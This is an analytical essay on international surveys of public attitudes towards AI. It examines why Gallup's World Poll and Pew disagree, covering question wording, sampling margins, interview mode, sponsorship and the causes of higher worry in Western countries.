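| Comparative, with no middle answer | 42 | none | 48 |

The table leaves out the ten people with no feelings either way. Some of them would probably choose the middle answer too, since their concern and excitement are technically equal. Pew's middle group therefore probably includes indifferent people as well as people with mixed feelings.

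How strongly people with mixed feelings must lean towards worry depends on the size of the positive lead. If *D* is that lead on the yes/no questions and *B* is the number of people with both feelings, worry comes out ahead on a question with no middle answer once the share of *B* leaning towards worry exceeds

1/2 + *D*/(2*B*).

In the example this is 1/2 + 10/80, or 62.5%, so 26 of the 40 are enough.

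Some real results are as close as the invented one. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that 68% of people in the 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG were optimistic about AI and 61% were worried. Between 29% and 61% must have been both. For worry to win a forced choice, more than about 56% to 62% of that group would have to choose it, depending on the group's size.

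Canada may be a similar case. Antipov reports that 64% of Canadians who have heard of AI are worried about it, yet Gallup counts Canada among its 34 favourable countries. More than 64% must therefore have at least one positive feeling, and more than 28% must have both positive and negative feelings. If the positive lead is narrow, a slight lean towards worry among people with mixed feelings would explain why Pew found so many more Canadians mainly concerned than mainly excited.

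The same explanation is much less convincing for the typical country in Gallup's poll. In a country that matches both of Gallup's medians, 72% report a positive feeling and 41% a negative one. Positive feelings lead by 31 points, and at most 41% of people can have both kinds of feeling. At least 88% of the people with both would have to lean towards worry for it to overtake excitement. That is possible but unlikely, so the format probably isn't the whole reason Pew and Gallup disagree about so many countries.

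This calculation assumes that people with only positive feelings would never choose Pew's "concerned" answer. Some might, because people can be concerned about what AI will do to schools without feeling worried when they think about AI. The problem is bigger on the positive side, because Pew's word is "excited" and Gallup accepts much milder feelings.

### Whether curiosity is a positive feeling

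The choice of emotions affects the answer, as does the format. Ipsos found excitement and nervousness nearly level in its AI Monitor, even though people could report both. Gallup's gap is much wider, probably in part because its positive total seems to include curiosity.

If Gallup did not count curiosity as positive, the positive total would lose only the people who reported no other positive emotion. Someone who was also happy about AI would still be included. Begeek does not say how many people reported curiosity as their only positive emotion. If 25 of the 70 people on the positive side of the example did, the positive total would fall to 45, which is 15 below the negative total of 60. In the country that matches Gallup's medians, the positive lead would disappear if curiosity was the only positive emotion for 31 of the 72, or 43%.

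Psychologists have good reasons to class curiosity as a pleasant emotion. The most widely used mood questionnaire, published by Watson, Clark and Tellegen in 1988, includes "interested" among its ten positive items, alongside "excited" and "enthusiastic". The psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, who studies what pleasant emotions are for, counts interest as one because it makes people explore and learn. This supports the optimists' view that curiosity about AI is a good sign.

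Other research separates wanting to know about a thing from liking it. In *The Psychology of Curiosity* (1994), the economist George Loewenstein described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation from noticing a gap in one's knowledge. People want to close the gap partly because it bothers them. Turner and Silvia (2006) showed people calm and disturbing paintings, and many found the disturbing ones interesting but not pleasant. In *The Pandora Effect* (2016), Hsee and Ruan gave participants pens that could deliver an electric shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they did not know which ones would shock them.

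Curiosity about AI could be positive or negative. A student who wants to find out what a chatbot can do is curious, and so is a translator who wants to find out how soon it will replace translators. Both would answer yes to a yes/no question about curiosity. It seems fair to count curiosity as openness to AI, but it is weak evidence of approval. Gallup could largely resolve this by publishing its totals with and without curiosity.

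Analysts of other surveys have also read neutral answers as favourable ones. Stanford HAI's *public opinion* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, ranks Southeast Asian countries among the most optimistic about AI, partly because more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expect AI to change their lives profoundly in the next three to five years. People who expect AI to take their jobs would also give that answer.

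### The habit of saying yes

Separate yes/no questions are also vulnerable to what survey researchers call acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes, or to agree, whatever the question. Some people do it to be polite to the interviewer. Others have not thought about the subject, and yes is an easy way to move on.

In *Response Styles in Cross-national Survey Research* (2006), Anne-Wil Harzing compared 26 countries and found large differences in acquiescence, which were related to how much a culture stresses group loyalty and deference to authority. Researchers have also often found more acquiescence among people with less schooling. Gallup's mix of home visits and telephone calls could add to the differences between countries, since it may be harder to keep saying no in person than by phone.

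Acquiescence, the tendency to answer yes regardless of the question, raises both totals on a list of pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Suppose 45 people in 100 actually have a positive feeling about AI, 35 have a negative one, and a tenth of those who should answer no on either side wrongly answer yes. The positive total rises to 50.5 and the negative total to 41.5, so the lead shrinks from ten points to nine. Acquiescence that affects both sides at the same rate cannot reverse a lead, but it makes more people appear to have mixed feelings.

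Mistaken yes answers could reverse a lead if they affected the two sides unequally. This could happen if the list had more emotions of one kind, because a single yes puts someone in the total for that kind. Suppose that 45 of 100 people have a positive feeling and 50 have a negative one, and that the list has four positive emotions and two negative ones. If each answer that should be no has an independent one-in-ten chance of coming out as yes, the totals are about 64 positive and 60 negative, so the positive side wrongly appears larger. Lau and Nugroho name happy, sad and worried as examples of Gallup's emotions. With curiosity, that makes two on each side, but the full list may be longer.

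People may also say yes more readily to pleasant emotions than to unpleasant ones. Telling a stranger that AI makes you happy is probably easier than admitting that it makes you sad, especially if you have no strong feelings about it.

Even so, acquiescence is unlikely to explain most of Gallup's result, because people who say yes to everything are counted in the negative total as well as the positive one. In the country with 72% positive and 41% negative, at least 31% of aware adults said yes to a positive emotion and no to every negative one, so they were not agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out. Acquiescence is a bigger problem when comparing levels between countries, such as Kenya's 87% with the median of 72%, because part of the difference could come from habits of answering.

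The habit of agreeing can also change the result of a single agree-or-disagree question. Ipsos found in 2026 that 49% of people across 32 countries agreed that AI's potential benefits outweigh its environmental costs, and 39% disagreed. If six in every hundred people agreed only out of habit and would otherwise have disagreed, the true figures would be 43% and 45%. A set of yes/no questions about both positive and negative emotions is partly protected against this.

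Pew's comparative question avoids the problem because it asks whether people are "more concerned" or "more excited" instead of asking for a yes or no. But people who don't want to think about the question can choose the middle answer, and Pew can't distinguish them from people who have weighed both feelings and found them equal.

### What people are asked to judge

The wording also affects which uses of AI people think of. Gallup's description of AI mentions chatbots and image generators, while Pew asks about the increased use of AI in daily life, which could bring to mind anything from a phone assistant to a hiring system.

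The International Social Survey Programme, a long-running collaboration between research institutes, asked about particular technologies instead in 2024. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports that about six in ten adults across 29 countries worried that AI would take over many jobs, 57% would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and about half would be uncomfortable having a robot operate on them. Americans were more concerned than average about jobs and driverless cars but close to the average on robot surgery. People in Japan and South Korea were more comfortable than most with both driverless cars and robot surgery. People answering a general question about AI have to combine such different opinions into one answer.

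The Philippines shows how much wording can matter even on the same subject. Concern there was the highest of the 29 countries on all three questions, including the one about jobs. But Lippert reports that when Pew asked in 2026 whether AI would lead to more or fewer jobs, the largest group of Filipinos was unsure. The surveys were two years apart, so opinion may have changed. People can also worry that AI will take jobs without being ready to predict how many jobs there will be in 20 years.

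Bautista and colleagues also calculated that differences between countries account for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in these attitudes. The rest is between people in the same country. Most countries are therefore divided, and where the two sides are close in size, a modest change in wording can change which side a country is counted on.

### The United States as a test

The United States is one of the few countries with enough recent surveys to test how far the wording matters. In Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, the founder of the research site Our World in Data compared five of them, all from 2026. More people gave a negative answer than a positive one in every survey:

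- Pew put its comparative question to 3,488 adults in June. The answers were 52% more concerned, 37% equally concerned and excited, and 9% more excited.
- Gallup and Bentley University asked 3,270 adults in May about AI's overall impact, with a middle answer. Only 9% chose the positive answer. In earlier rounds the choice was between more harm than good, more good than harm, and equal amounts of both.
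- Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI will do more harm or more good. Harm led by 55% to 34%.
- The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July and also found more negative views than positive ones.
- Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October, for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, how good or bad AI is for society. It was "extremely bad" for 17% and "extremely good" for 2%.

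All five used random samples. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the others used online panels whose members the pollsters had recruited at random. Roser left out polls of people who sign up online to take surveys, because the results can be badly wrong. One such poll suggested that a fifth of American adults under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew put the same question to a random sample and got only 3%.

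The wording greatly affects how far negative answers outnumber positive ones. Concern beats excitement by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but harm beats good by only about 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac seems not to have offered a middle answer, since only 11% gave neither of the two main ones. The Ipsos survey for Google, which also had no middle answer, found 33% of Americans more excited and 66% more concerned in autumn 2025, while Pew had found 10% and 50% that June. The questions and samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many Americans who take a middle answer would lean towards excitement if they had to choose. The 9% who were more excited than concerned in Pew's survey is therefore a poor estimate of how many Americans see something good in AI.

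Trends also depend on stable wording. In Pew's surveys, concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in 2021 and now outnumber them by more than five to one. In 2021, though, Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. The answer options have stayed the same, and Pew treats the results as one trend. The new wording probably explains little of such a large shift, but ChatGPT did not exist in November 2021, so people were also judging a different technology. In the Bentley survey, by contrast, Gallup reports that American attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults.

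Some questions make it easy to express worry. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" and 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser adds these together and concludes that 73% believe there is a risk. That is a fair reading of the words, but people have to accept very little to agree that something "could potentially" happen. Someone who had never thought about the danger before the call might still say they were somewhat concerned, so the 38% is better evidence of serious worry.

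Gallup's surveys differ from each other almost as much as surveys from different companies do. In the World Poll, 36% of American adults who are aware of AI expect it to do their country more good than harm, four times the 9% who gave the positive answer in Gallup's Bentley survey that same spring. The questions also differ in other ways, but the middle answer in the Bentley survey probably explains much of the gap. The World Poll's 36% is very close to the 34% in Quinnipiac's poll.

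The closest comparison would be with the share of Americans who have at least one positive feeling about AI. Antipov and Begeek report that 74% of aware American adults are worried but do not give the positive share. The positive share must be smaller than the share with a negative feeling, which is at least 74%, but it could be a majority. For example, if 60% had a positive feeling, 78% had a negative one and 51% had both, 9% would have only positive feelings, the same as the share who are mainly excited in Pew's survey.

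In the World Poll, more Americans report negative feelings about AI than positive ones, even though people can report both and curiosity seems to count as positive. More Americans must therefore have only negative feelings than only positive ones. That makes the American result much less dependent on wording than Canada's, where the more common kind of feeling changes with the question.

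## Which people and countries the count represents

Gallup's figure of 34 out of 37 is a count of countries, and the percentages behind it describe only people who have heard of AI. Retellings can easily obscure both points. Chalfant's headline refers to "adults worldwide", and ABC Color reported the count as 92% of the nations surveyed, which is correct but could be misread as 92% of people.

### The 37 countries and the world

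News reports name at least 18 of the 37:

- **Western countries:** the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, the Netherlands, Malta and New Zealand
- **Asia:** China, Singapore, Vietnam and Bangladesh
- **Middle East and North Africa:** Egypt, Israel and Palestine
- **Sub-Saharan Africa:** Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria
- **Latin America:** Colombia

According to rounded United Nations population estimates, the world has about 6.2 billion adults aged 15 or over. Roughly a third of them, about 2.1 billion, live in these 18 countries. If the other 19 countries are typical in size, all 37 together hold about 40% of the world's adults. Even if the 19 were the most populous of the remaining countries (Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil and so on), the total would be about 60%.

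China has about 2,500 times as many adults as Malta (nearly 1.2 billion compared with fewer than half a million), but each counts as one country. The three exceptions are 8% of the countries but have about 14% of the adults, if the 40% estimate is right, because the United States is so populous.

Counting people instead of countries would probably still give a favourable picture. China would make up nearly half of the total, and 90% of adults there who are aware of AI report a positive feeling. But the result would then depend mainly on China, and on how freely people there speak to interviewers.

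India is by far the largest country missing from the first results. It has about 1.1 billion adults, more than half as many as the 18 named countries combined.

The evidence on India is mixed. Indians leaned strongly towards excitement in Ipsos's survey for Google. But *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), by the Canadian research firm GlobeScan, compares young people in 33 countries and finds the most concern in India and the United States. In each, 40% of Generation Z called the dangers of AI "very serious" in 2025. People can evidently think AI very dangerous and still have pleasant feelings about it, so this share is a poor guide to Gallup's balance of feelings. It was 34% in Kenya, one of the most positive countries in Gallup's poll, but only 25% in Egypt, one of Gallup's exceptions.

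Among the other missing countries, Australia could fall inside or outside the 34, since Pew found it only slightly more concerned than Canada, which is one of them. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, based on an August 2025 survey, suggests that Germany and France may be no more negative than Britain, which is also among the 34.

The first 37 countries are the ones whose results Gallup had ready, not a random sample of the world's countries, so a margin of error for "34 of 37" would be meaningless. The remaining countries could differ from them. Still, if Gallup reaches 140 countries, most would have positive balances even if nearly two-thirds of the remaining 103 turned out negative. A majority is 71, and 34 countries are already positive, so 37 more would be enough.

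### Aware adults and all adults

Gallup's percentages for feelings, expected benefits and trust are shares of adults who are aware of AI. The counts of 34 countries for feelings and 25 for expected benefits are therefore based on the same group. Chalfant mentions the restriction when reporting expected benefits but not when reporting feelings, which makes the count of 34 appear to be based on all adults.

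The share of all adults who are known to feel a certain way about AI is the share among aware adults multiplied by the proportion of adults who are aware. If half of a country's adults have heard of AI, and 70% of those feel positive and 40% feel negative, then 35% of all adults are known to feel positive and 20% negative. Both shares shrink by the same proportion, so positive feelings still lead, and the choice of base can't move a country into or out of the 34.

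Counting all adults, not just those aware of AI, shrinks the lead of positive over negative feelings. In a country that matched all of Gallup's medians, with 81% awareness, 72% positive and 41% negative, 58% of all adults would be positive and 33% negative, so the lead would fall from 31 points to 25. In Singapore, the positive share would fall only from 89% to 85%. In Malawi, it could not exceed 12%, because only the 12% of adults aware of AI were asked about their feelings.

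Claims about majorities depend more on whether adults who are unaware of AI are counted. When 81% of adults are aware of AI, about 62% of those aware must share a view for half of all adults to hold it. In 25 countries, most aware adults expect AI to improve their lives, and in 18, most expect it to help the country. Both numbers would probably be lower if Gallup counted all adults. Nigeria would no longer be among the 18 if awareness there is still near the 61% that Pew found in 2025.

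Adults who have heard of AI also differ from other adults in their country. In Pew's 2025 survey, Poushter and colleagues found that young adults, men, people with more education and people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI. Where nearly everyone has heard of AI, these differences hardly affect who answers Gallup's questions. But in a country like Malawi, the people answering are probably younger, better educated and more urban than other adults there.

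India will raise the same problem. Fewer than half of Indians had heard even a little about AI in 2025, and only 14% had heard a lot, according to Pew Research Center. Gallup's first figures for India may therefore describe the opinions of a minority in a country with more adults than Europe and North America combined.

Gallup asks only adults who have heard of AI how they feel about it, so the results can change as awareness spreads. If people who hear of AI later are less enthusiastic than those who heard of it early, the positive share of aware adults will fall even if nobody changes their mind. Anyone comparing the 2026 figures with a later round will first need to check how much awareness has changed.

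### How large a lead has to be

Gallup's count can also misclassify a country by chance. The usual margin of error of about three points for a sample of 1,000 applies to a single percentage, but the count depends on the gap between two percentages from the same sample, and many respondents are included in both.

To find the margin for the gap, give each person a score:

- +1 for only positive feelings
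- −1 for only negative feelings
- 0 for both or neither

The average score is the lead. If *b* is the share with only positive feelings, *c* the share with only negative ones and *n* the number of people asked, the variance of the lead is

(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²) / *n*.

In the invented group of 100 people used to compare question formats, 30 had only positive feelings and 20 had only negative ones. With the same proportions in a simple random sample of 1,000, the variance of the lead is (0.30 + 0.20 − 0.01)/1,000 = 0.00049. Multiplying its square root, about 0.022, by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4.3 points. The ten-point lead in the example is larger than this margin, but a three-point lead could be due to chance.

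Clustering and weighting make a poll less precise. Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate from the real sample divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. With a design effect of 1.5, 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 667 would in a simple random sample. The margin of error is multiplied by the square root of 1.5, which raises it from 4.3 points to 5.3.

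Awareness matters here too, because *n* is the number of adults aware of AI, not the full sample. The table keeps the same mix of feelings and assumes 1,000 interviews in each country.

| Country | Aware adults interviewed | Margin for the lead, simple random sample | Margin with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 960 | 4.4 points | 5.4 points |
| A country with median awareness | 810 | 4.8 points | 5.9 points |
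| Colombia | 570 | 5.7 points | 7.0 points |
| Malawi | 120 | 12.5 points | 15.3 points |

Malawi would need a lead of about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation for it.

Among countries with high awareness, the gap between positive and negative feelings is probably smallest in the West. According to Antipov, 67% of aware adults in the Netherlands are worried, the highest share in any country but the United States, so the Dutch positive total must be higher still. If that total were 70%, the lead would be at most three points, within the margin of error, but it could also be 85%, which would be a clear lead.

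Six of the 34 countries have worried majorities and rank near the top of the poll for worry: the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta. If all six really belonged on the negative side, which is very unlikely, the count would be 28 of 37. Moving Malawi as well would make it 27. Sampling error could change the exact number, but it would almost certainly not remove the majority.

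### Telephone calls, home visits and candour

Gallup mostly interviews people by phone in the countries where worry about AI is high and in person at home in the countries where enthusiasm is strongest. Some of the difference between regions could come from the interview method.

*Telephone versus Face-to-Face Interviewing of National Probability Samples with Long Questionnaires* (Holbrook, Green and Krosnick, 2003) compared the two methods using large American surveys. People interviewed by telephone were less engaged, more suspicious of the interview, and more inclined to present themselves in a good light and to say yes regardless of the question. If that holds elsewhere, Gallup's telephone interviews in the West would have more careless yes answers than its home visits, about both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. This gives no obvious reason to think that home visits created the enthusiasm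 in Asia and Africa, though the study covered only Americans and is more than twenty years old.

Having an interviewer at all may matter more. In a 2015 experiment, the Pew Research Center randomly assigned members of its American panel to answer the same 60 questions by telephone or online. The answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, and people speaking to an interviewer described their lives more favourably. Gallup's poll might therefore record slightly more positive feelings about AI than an anonymous web form would. A shift of that size could change a close result, but it could not explain the 31-point difference between Gallup's two medians.

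People may be less candid in surveys where criticism can be risky. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Carter, Carter and Schick tested this with list experiments. Each participant sees a list of statements and reports only how many they agree with. Half of the participants get one extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the two groups' averages shows the share of people who agree with it without revealing any individual's answer. More than 90% of Chinese participants supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but support was between 50% and 70% in the list experiments.

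The distortion is sometimes smaller. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used the same method in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) and found support for Putin within ten points of the figure from direct questions.

The Chinese government promotes AI as a national goal, so although most people presumably find AI a safer subject than the ruling party, doubting that it will help the country may feel like criticising policy. Admitting to worry or denying curiosity seems less risky. The figure of 93% for Chinese respondents who expect a national benefit is therefore less trustworthy than the 90% for those who report a positive feeling.

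Two results suggest that caution in front of interviewers does not explain all the answers. Only 58% of Chinese respondents trust AI to be accurate, and people anxious to praise AI would probably have praised its accuracy too. In Egypt, where criticism of the government can also be dangerous, negative feelings outnumbered positive ones.

The Egyptian result is also surprising because Melbourne Business School lists Egypt with China, India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as the six emerging economies that most consistently show high use, trust and acceptance of AI. That survey was online, and people who join online panels in Egypt are likely to be more educated and more comfortable with technology than the aware adults Gallup can reach. The two surveys also took place more than a year apart and asked different questions. Gallup's sample probably represents Egyptians as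 a whole better. If so, online surveys may also overstate enthusiasm in other emerging economies, including India.

Gallup leaves out places too dangerous for its staff, which may have excluded part of the population in Palestine, most likely in Gaza. Including people in a war zone would probably not have made the result more positive.

### Microsoft's part

Accounts of Microsoft's role differ. Lau and Nugroho write that Gallup is measuring AI awareness, use and attitudes "in partnership with Microsoft". Begeek describes a survey that Gallup carried out for Microsoft, which would make the company a client. Lau and Nugroho do not say who paid for the questions, who approved the wording or whether Microsoft could comment on the results before publication. Their account of the test interviews also does not indicate that Gallup promised to publish whatever it found.

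Microsoft sells AI products and also treats greater use of AI as progress, so it has a reason to want evidence that people welcome AI. It publishes a ranking of countries by how widely they use AI. In *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), the company put use at 17.8% of the world's working-age population in the first quarter of the year, up from 16.3%, and wrote that the United States had "finally started to move up" the ranking, from 24th to 21st.

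A survey's sponsor can affect how people answer. In *What Is Sexual Harassment? It Depends on Who Asks!* (2007), Galesic and Tourangeau gave people the same questionnaire under the name of either a group campaigning against sexual harassment or a neutral research institute. Those who saw the campaigners' name reported more harassment. This could have happened in the World Poll only if respondents knew of Microsoft's involvement. The AI questions are a small part of a long interview, so most people probably had no reason to think of the company, unless an interviewer named one of its products as an example of AI.

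A sponsor can also influence the choice of questions and how results are presented. None of Gallup's five measures covers job losses, the subject on which Pew found the most pessimism, or whether governments should regulate AI more strictly. Asking about each emotion separately raises both totals, but the test interviews gave Gallup a good reason to do so. Treating curiosity as a positive feeling is harder to defend and favours the result an AI company would prefer, though that does not show that Microsoft asked for it.

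Gallup also published findings that Microsoft, which sponsored the poll, is unlikely to have wanted. Negative feelings lead in the United States, Microsoft's home country, and only four of the 37 countries have a majority of respondents with a high level of trust in AI's accuracy. A sponsor that suppressed bad news would probably have removed these findings first.

Research in other fields gives some idea of how much a sponsor can affect results. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review of drug and medical device studies, found that research paid for by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other research. Election polls are a closer comparison. The American website FiveThirtyEight estimated that polls released by political campaigns overstate support for their own candidate by four or five points, partly because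 campaigns withhold disappointing polls. If Microsoft's involvement had tilted Gallup's results by that much, a few of the countries with the narrowest margins could be counted wrongly, but positive feelings would still lead by more than 25 points in a country that matched Gallup's medians.

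## Why the United States and other Western countries worry more

In the World Poll, 74% of American adults who have heard of AI reported that it makes them feel worried, the highest share in the 37 countries. Gil (2026), in *Americans Are a Lot More Worried About AI*, an article for the technology site Gizmodo, gives the same American figure as Begeek and lists the countries that come next:

- the Netherlands, 67%
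- Canada, 64%
- the United Kingdom, 63%
- New Zealand, 61%
- Ireland, 60%

Pablo Diego-Rosell of Gallup told Gault that Malta is also among the most worried countries. Seven of the eight most worried countries are therefore rich and Western. Gil does not name the eighth. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West" because worry is high in these countries even though many people there use AI.

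Americans have less enthusiasm to balance their worry than people in the other six countries, including Canada and the Netherlands, where positive feelings still outnumber negative ones. Americans also have low expectations. About 36% expect AI mostly to help their country, which is within sampling error of the 35% in Egypt and 34% in Bangladesh that Gil reports. Optimists outnumber pessimists on this question in 29 of the 37 countries.

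Ipsos' *Why do we worry so much about AI?* reports that Americans in its surveys are about as nervous about AI as people elsewhere but less enthusiastic than people in most countries. Gallup and Ipsos disagree about whether Americans are unusually worried, but both find that they have unusually little hope.

### Is worry uniquely Western?

Diego-Rosell had not yet seen results from Germany or France when he called worry about AI "uniquely Western", but those two countries will probably fit the pattern. Gil cites a September 2026 poll by Public First for the news outlet Politico, in which roughly half of adults in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Germany said AI was already good enough and supported pausing its development.

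The claim that high worry is unique to the West is harder to defend. In Gallup's data, negative feelings also lead in Egypt and Palestine. In Pew's 2025 survey, concern was only two points lower in Brazil than in the United States, and the Philippines was the most concerned of the 29 countries that Bautista and colleagues compared. Other non-Western countries are very relaxed. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) highlights South Korea and India. In India, only 19% of people in the Pew survey were more concerned than excited. High worry seems to be the norm in Western countries, but it also occurs in some others.

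Demographics probably explain little of the greater worry in Western countries. Poushter and colleagues found that older adults, women, people with less education and people who use the internet less were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. Western populations are older than those of Kenya or Nigeria, which should raise worry, but they are also better educated and more often online, which should lower it. South Koreans are older on average than Americans and were the least concerned in the survey.

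### Fear for jobs

Rich countries have more office workers, and current AI is good at office work. In *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging ones and 26% in low-income countries. They expected about half of the affected jobs in advanced economies to benefit.

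Public opinion follows a similar pattern, as answers to Pew's question about jobs showed. In June, GZERO Media (2026) reported on a Public First poll which found that people in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic about AI. Fears for white-collar and entry-level jobs were especially acute in those countries. Opinion on whether AI would make society better or worse was, on balance, most negative in the United States and Canada.

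Singapore fits this explanation worst, as Gil points out. The IMF estimates that 77% of its workers are highly exposed to AI, yet Singaporeans are among the most positive people in Gallup's poll. South Korea also fits poorly, because people there are excited about AI even though many expect job losses.

People's worry about AI may depend more on how much they would lose with their job than on how likely they are to lose it. Many Americans get their health insurance through an employer, while Singapore's government gives its citizens credits for training courses and in 2024 added S$4,000 for everyone aged 40 or over. A weak safety net may add to worry in the United States, but it can't be what the seven Western countries have in common. In the Netherlands, unemployment benefit lasts up to two years, and worry is second only to the American level.

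### Distrust of government and companies

People may also worry because they doubt that anyone will keep AI under control. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. Only 22% of Greeks trusted theirs, so Ipsos' *America's AI Angst* goes too far in calling Americans "uniquely distrustful" of their government on this point. Greeks were also among the most concerned about AI, which fits this explanation well.

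Trust and optimism also go together in Asia. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans expect less from AI and are more sceptical. The link between trust and optimism would explain Singapore's result, which the jobs explanation does not.

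Americans do not trust companies much either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives net trust scores on AI, which are normally the share who trust a person or institution minus the share who don't. The scores were +16 for respondents themselves, +7 for family members and +5 for friends. Every other group and institution tested, including news organisations and AI companies, had a negative score. These figures cover only the United States, so they can't show whether Americans distrust AI companies more than Singaporeans or Canadians do.

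Differences between the American parties suggest that distrust of regulation does not cause much of the worry about AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. This trust seems to depend on which party is in power. But in Pew's American survey of June 2025, Democrats were about as worried as Republicans, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

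The Netherlands, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland also fit this explanation poorly. All four are in Gallup's worried group, but in a 2023 survey by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, their people were more likely than average to trust their national government. British trust was well below average. So distrust fits the United States and the United Kingdom better than it fits the other worried countries.

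Where trust and optimism go together, either could lead to the other. Pew notes that people who are more enthusiastic about AI are generally more likely to trust their country to regulate it. Someone who already dislikes AI may doubt that any government could handle it.

### News coverage and the developers' own warnings

Gault suggests that Americans are worried partly because they keep hearing that they should be. Much of AI is built and first used in the United States, and people at the companies building it have warned that it could end all life on Earth. Gil also points to years of headlines about lost jobs, AI "going rogue" and data centres that use huge amounts of electricity and water, but concedes that the surveys do not show exactly why people in rich Western countries are so nervous.

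The most recent warnings came too late to explain Gallup's results. Gallup finished its interviews in July 2026, and some of the warnings that Gault and Gil mention date from September, when the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Earlier ones could have had an effect. Pew's American surveys show when concern grew:

| Date of survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
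| December 2022 | 38% |
| August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

Nearly all of the increase came in the eight months after December 2022. ChatGPT spread quickly in that period, and in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. Many people may have changed their minds because of the publicity or because they used a capable chatbot for the first time. The total has changed little in the three years since, despite further warnings.

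The best evidence that news coverage matters is the difference between English-speaking countries and other Western ones. YouGov found people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States consistently more likely to be negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. All nine countries are rich, so wealth can't easily explain the difference. Five of the seven countries in Gallup's worried group are mainly English-speaking, English is an official language in Malta, and most Dutch people speak it well. American news and arguments about AI reach all seven easily.

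Singaporeans can read the same alarming headlines as Americans, because English is the main language of their schools, government and business. Kenya and Nigeria also use English as an official language, and people there are very positive about AI. Pew found as much concern in Italy, which is not an English-speaking country, as in the United States. If coverage makes the difference, it probably depends on what national newspapers and broadcasters choose to report, and comparing that would take a study of the coverage itself.

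Data centres may be a more local source of worry. They used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, and the Dutch government restricted very large ones in 2022 after a dispute over a site planned for Meta. But Singapore, outside the West, also has so many that it stopped approving new ones for about three years from 2019. Gallup didn't ask what caused people's emotions, so its results can't show how many Irish or Dutch people were worried about data centres raising their electricity bills.

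### Wealth and how much people have to gain

One explanation is that people in rich countries have less to gain from AI and more to lose. A free chatbot that explains a medical letter or helps with algebra is more useful to someone with no doctor or tutor nearby. The broadest support for this explanation comes from a 47-country study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Melbourne Business School reports that 39% of people in advanced economies trust AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Worry is the dominant emotion in many advanced economies.

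Singapore and Israel do not fit this pattern, because people there seem to combine wealth and heavy use of AI with goodwill towards it. Both countries have very high rates of daily use, and income per person in Singapore, adjusted for prices, is higher than in the United States. Israel also stood out for excitement in Pew's surveys, and Gil names it, along with Vietnam, China and Nigeria, as one of only four countries in Gallup's poll where most adults aware of AI have a high level of trust in its accuracy.

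Having a lot to gain doesn't always make people hopeful either. Bangladesh and Egypt are much poorer than the countries in the worried group, but they have the lowest shares of people who expect AI to mostly help their country. People may see what AI could do for them and still doubt that the benefits will reach a country with unreliable electricity, expensive data or few good jobs.

A more promising idea, though still a guess, is that people judge AI by what earlier technology did for their country. Singapore, South Korea and Israel all became rich within living memory, partly by making electronics or software, and China has grown even faster. Older Americans are more likely to associate automation with factory closures. Ireland is a strong counterexample. It has also become much richer since the 1990s, helped considerably by American technology companies, yet 60% of its adults who are aware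 of AI are worried.

### A general mood of worry

Anxious people may say that AI worries them simply because many things do. The World Poll is well suited to testing this because Gallup uses it each year to ask people whether they felt worry, stress, sadness or anger during a lot of the previous day.

Employee stress matches feelings about AI in some regions but not others. Gallup's *State of the Global Workplace 2023*, which draws on World Poll interviews, found that about half of employees in the United States and Canada had felt a lot of stress the day before. The share was far lower in Southeast Asia, where people are most optimistic about AI. But East Asian employees were as stressed as North American ones, even though China, which has most of East Asia's workers, had the highest share of positive feelings in Gallup's AI poll.

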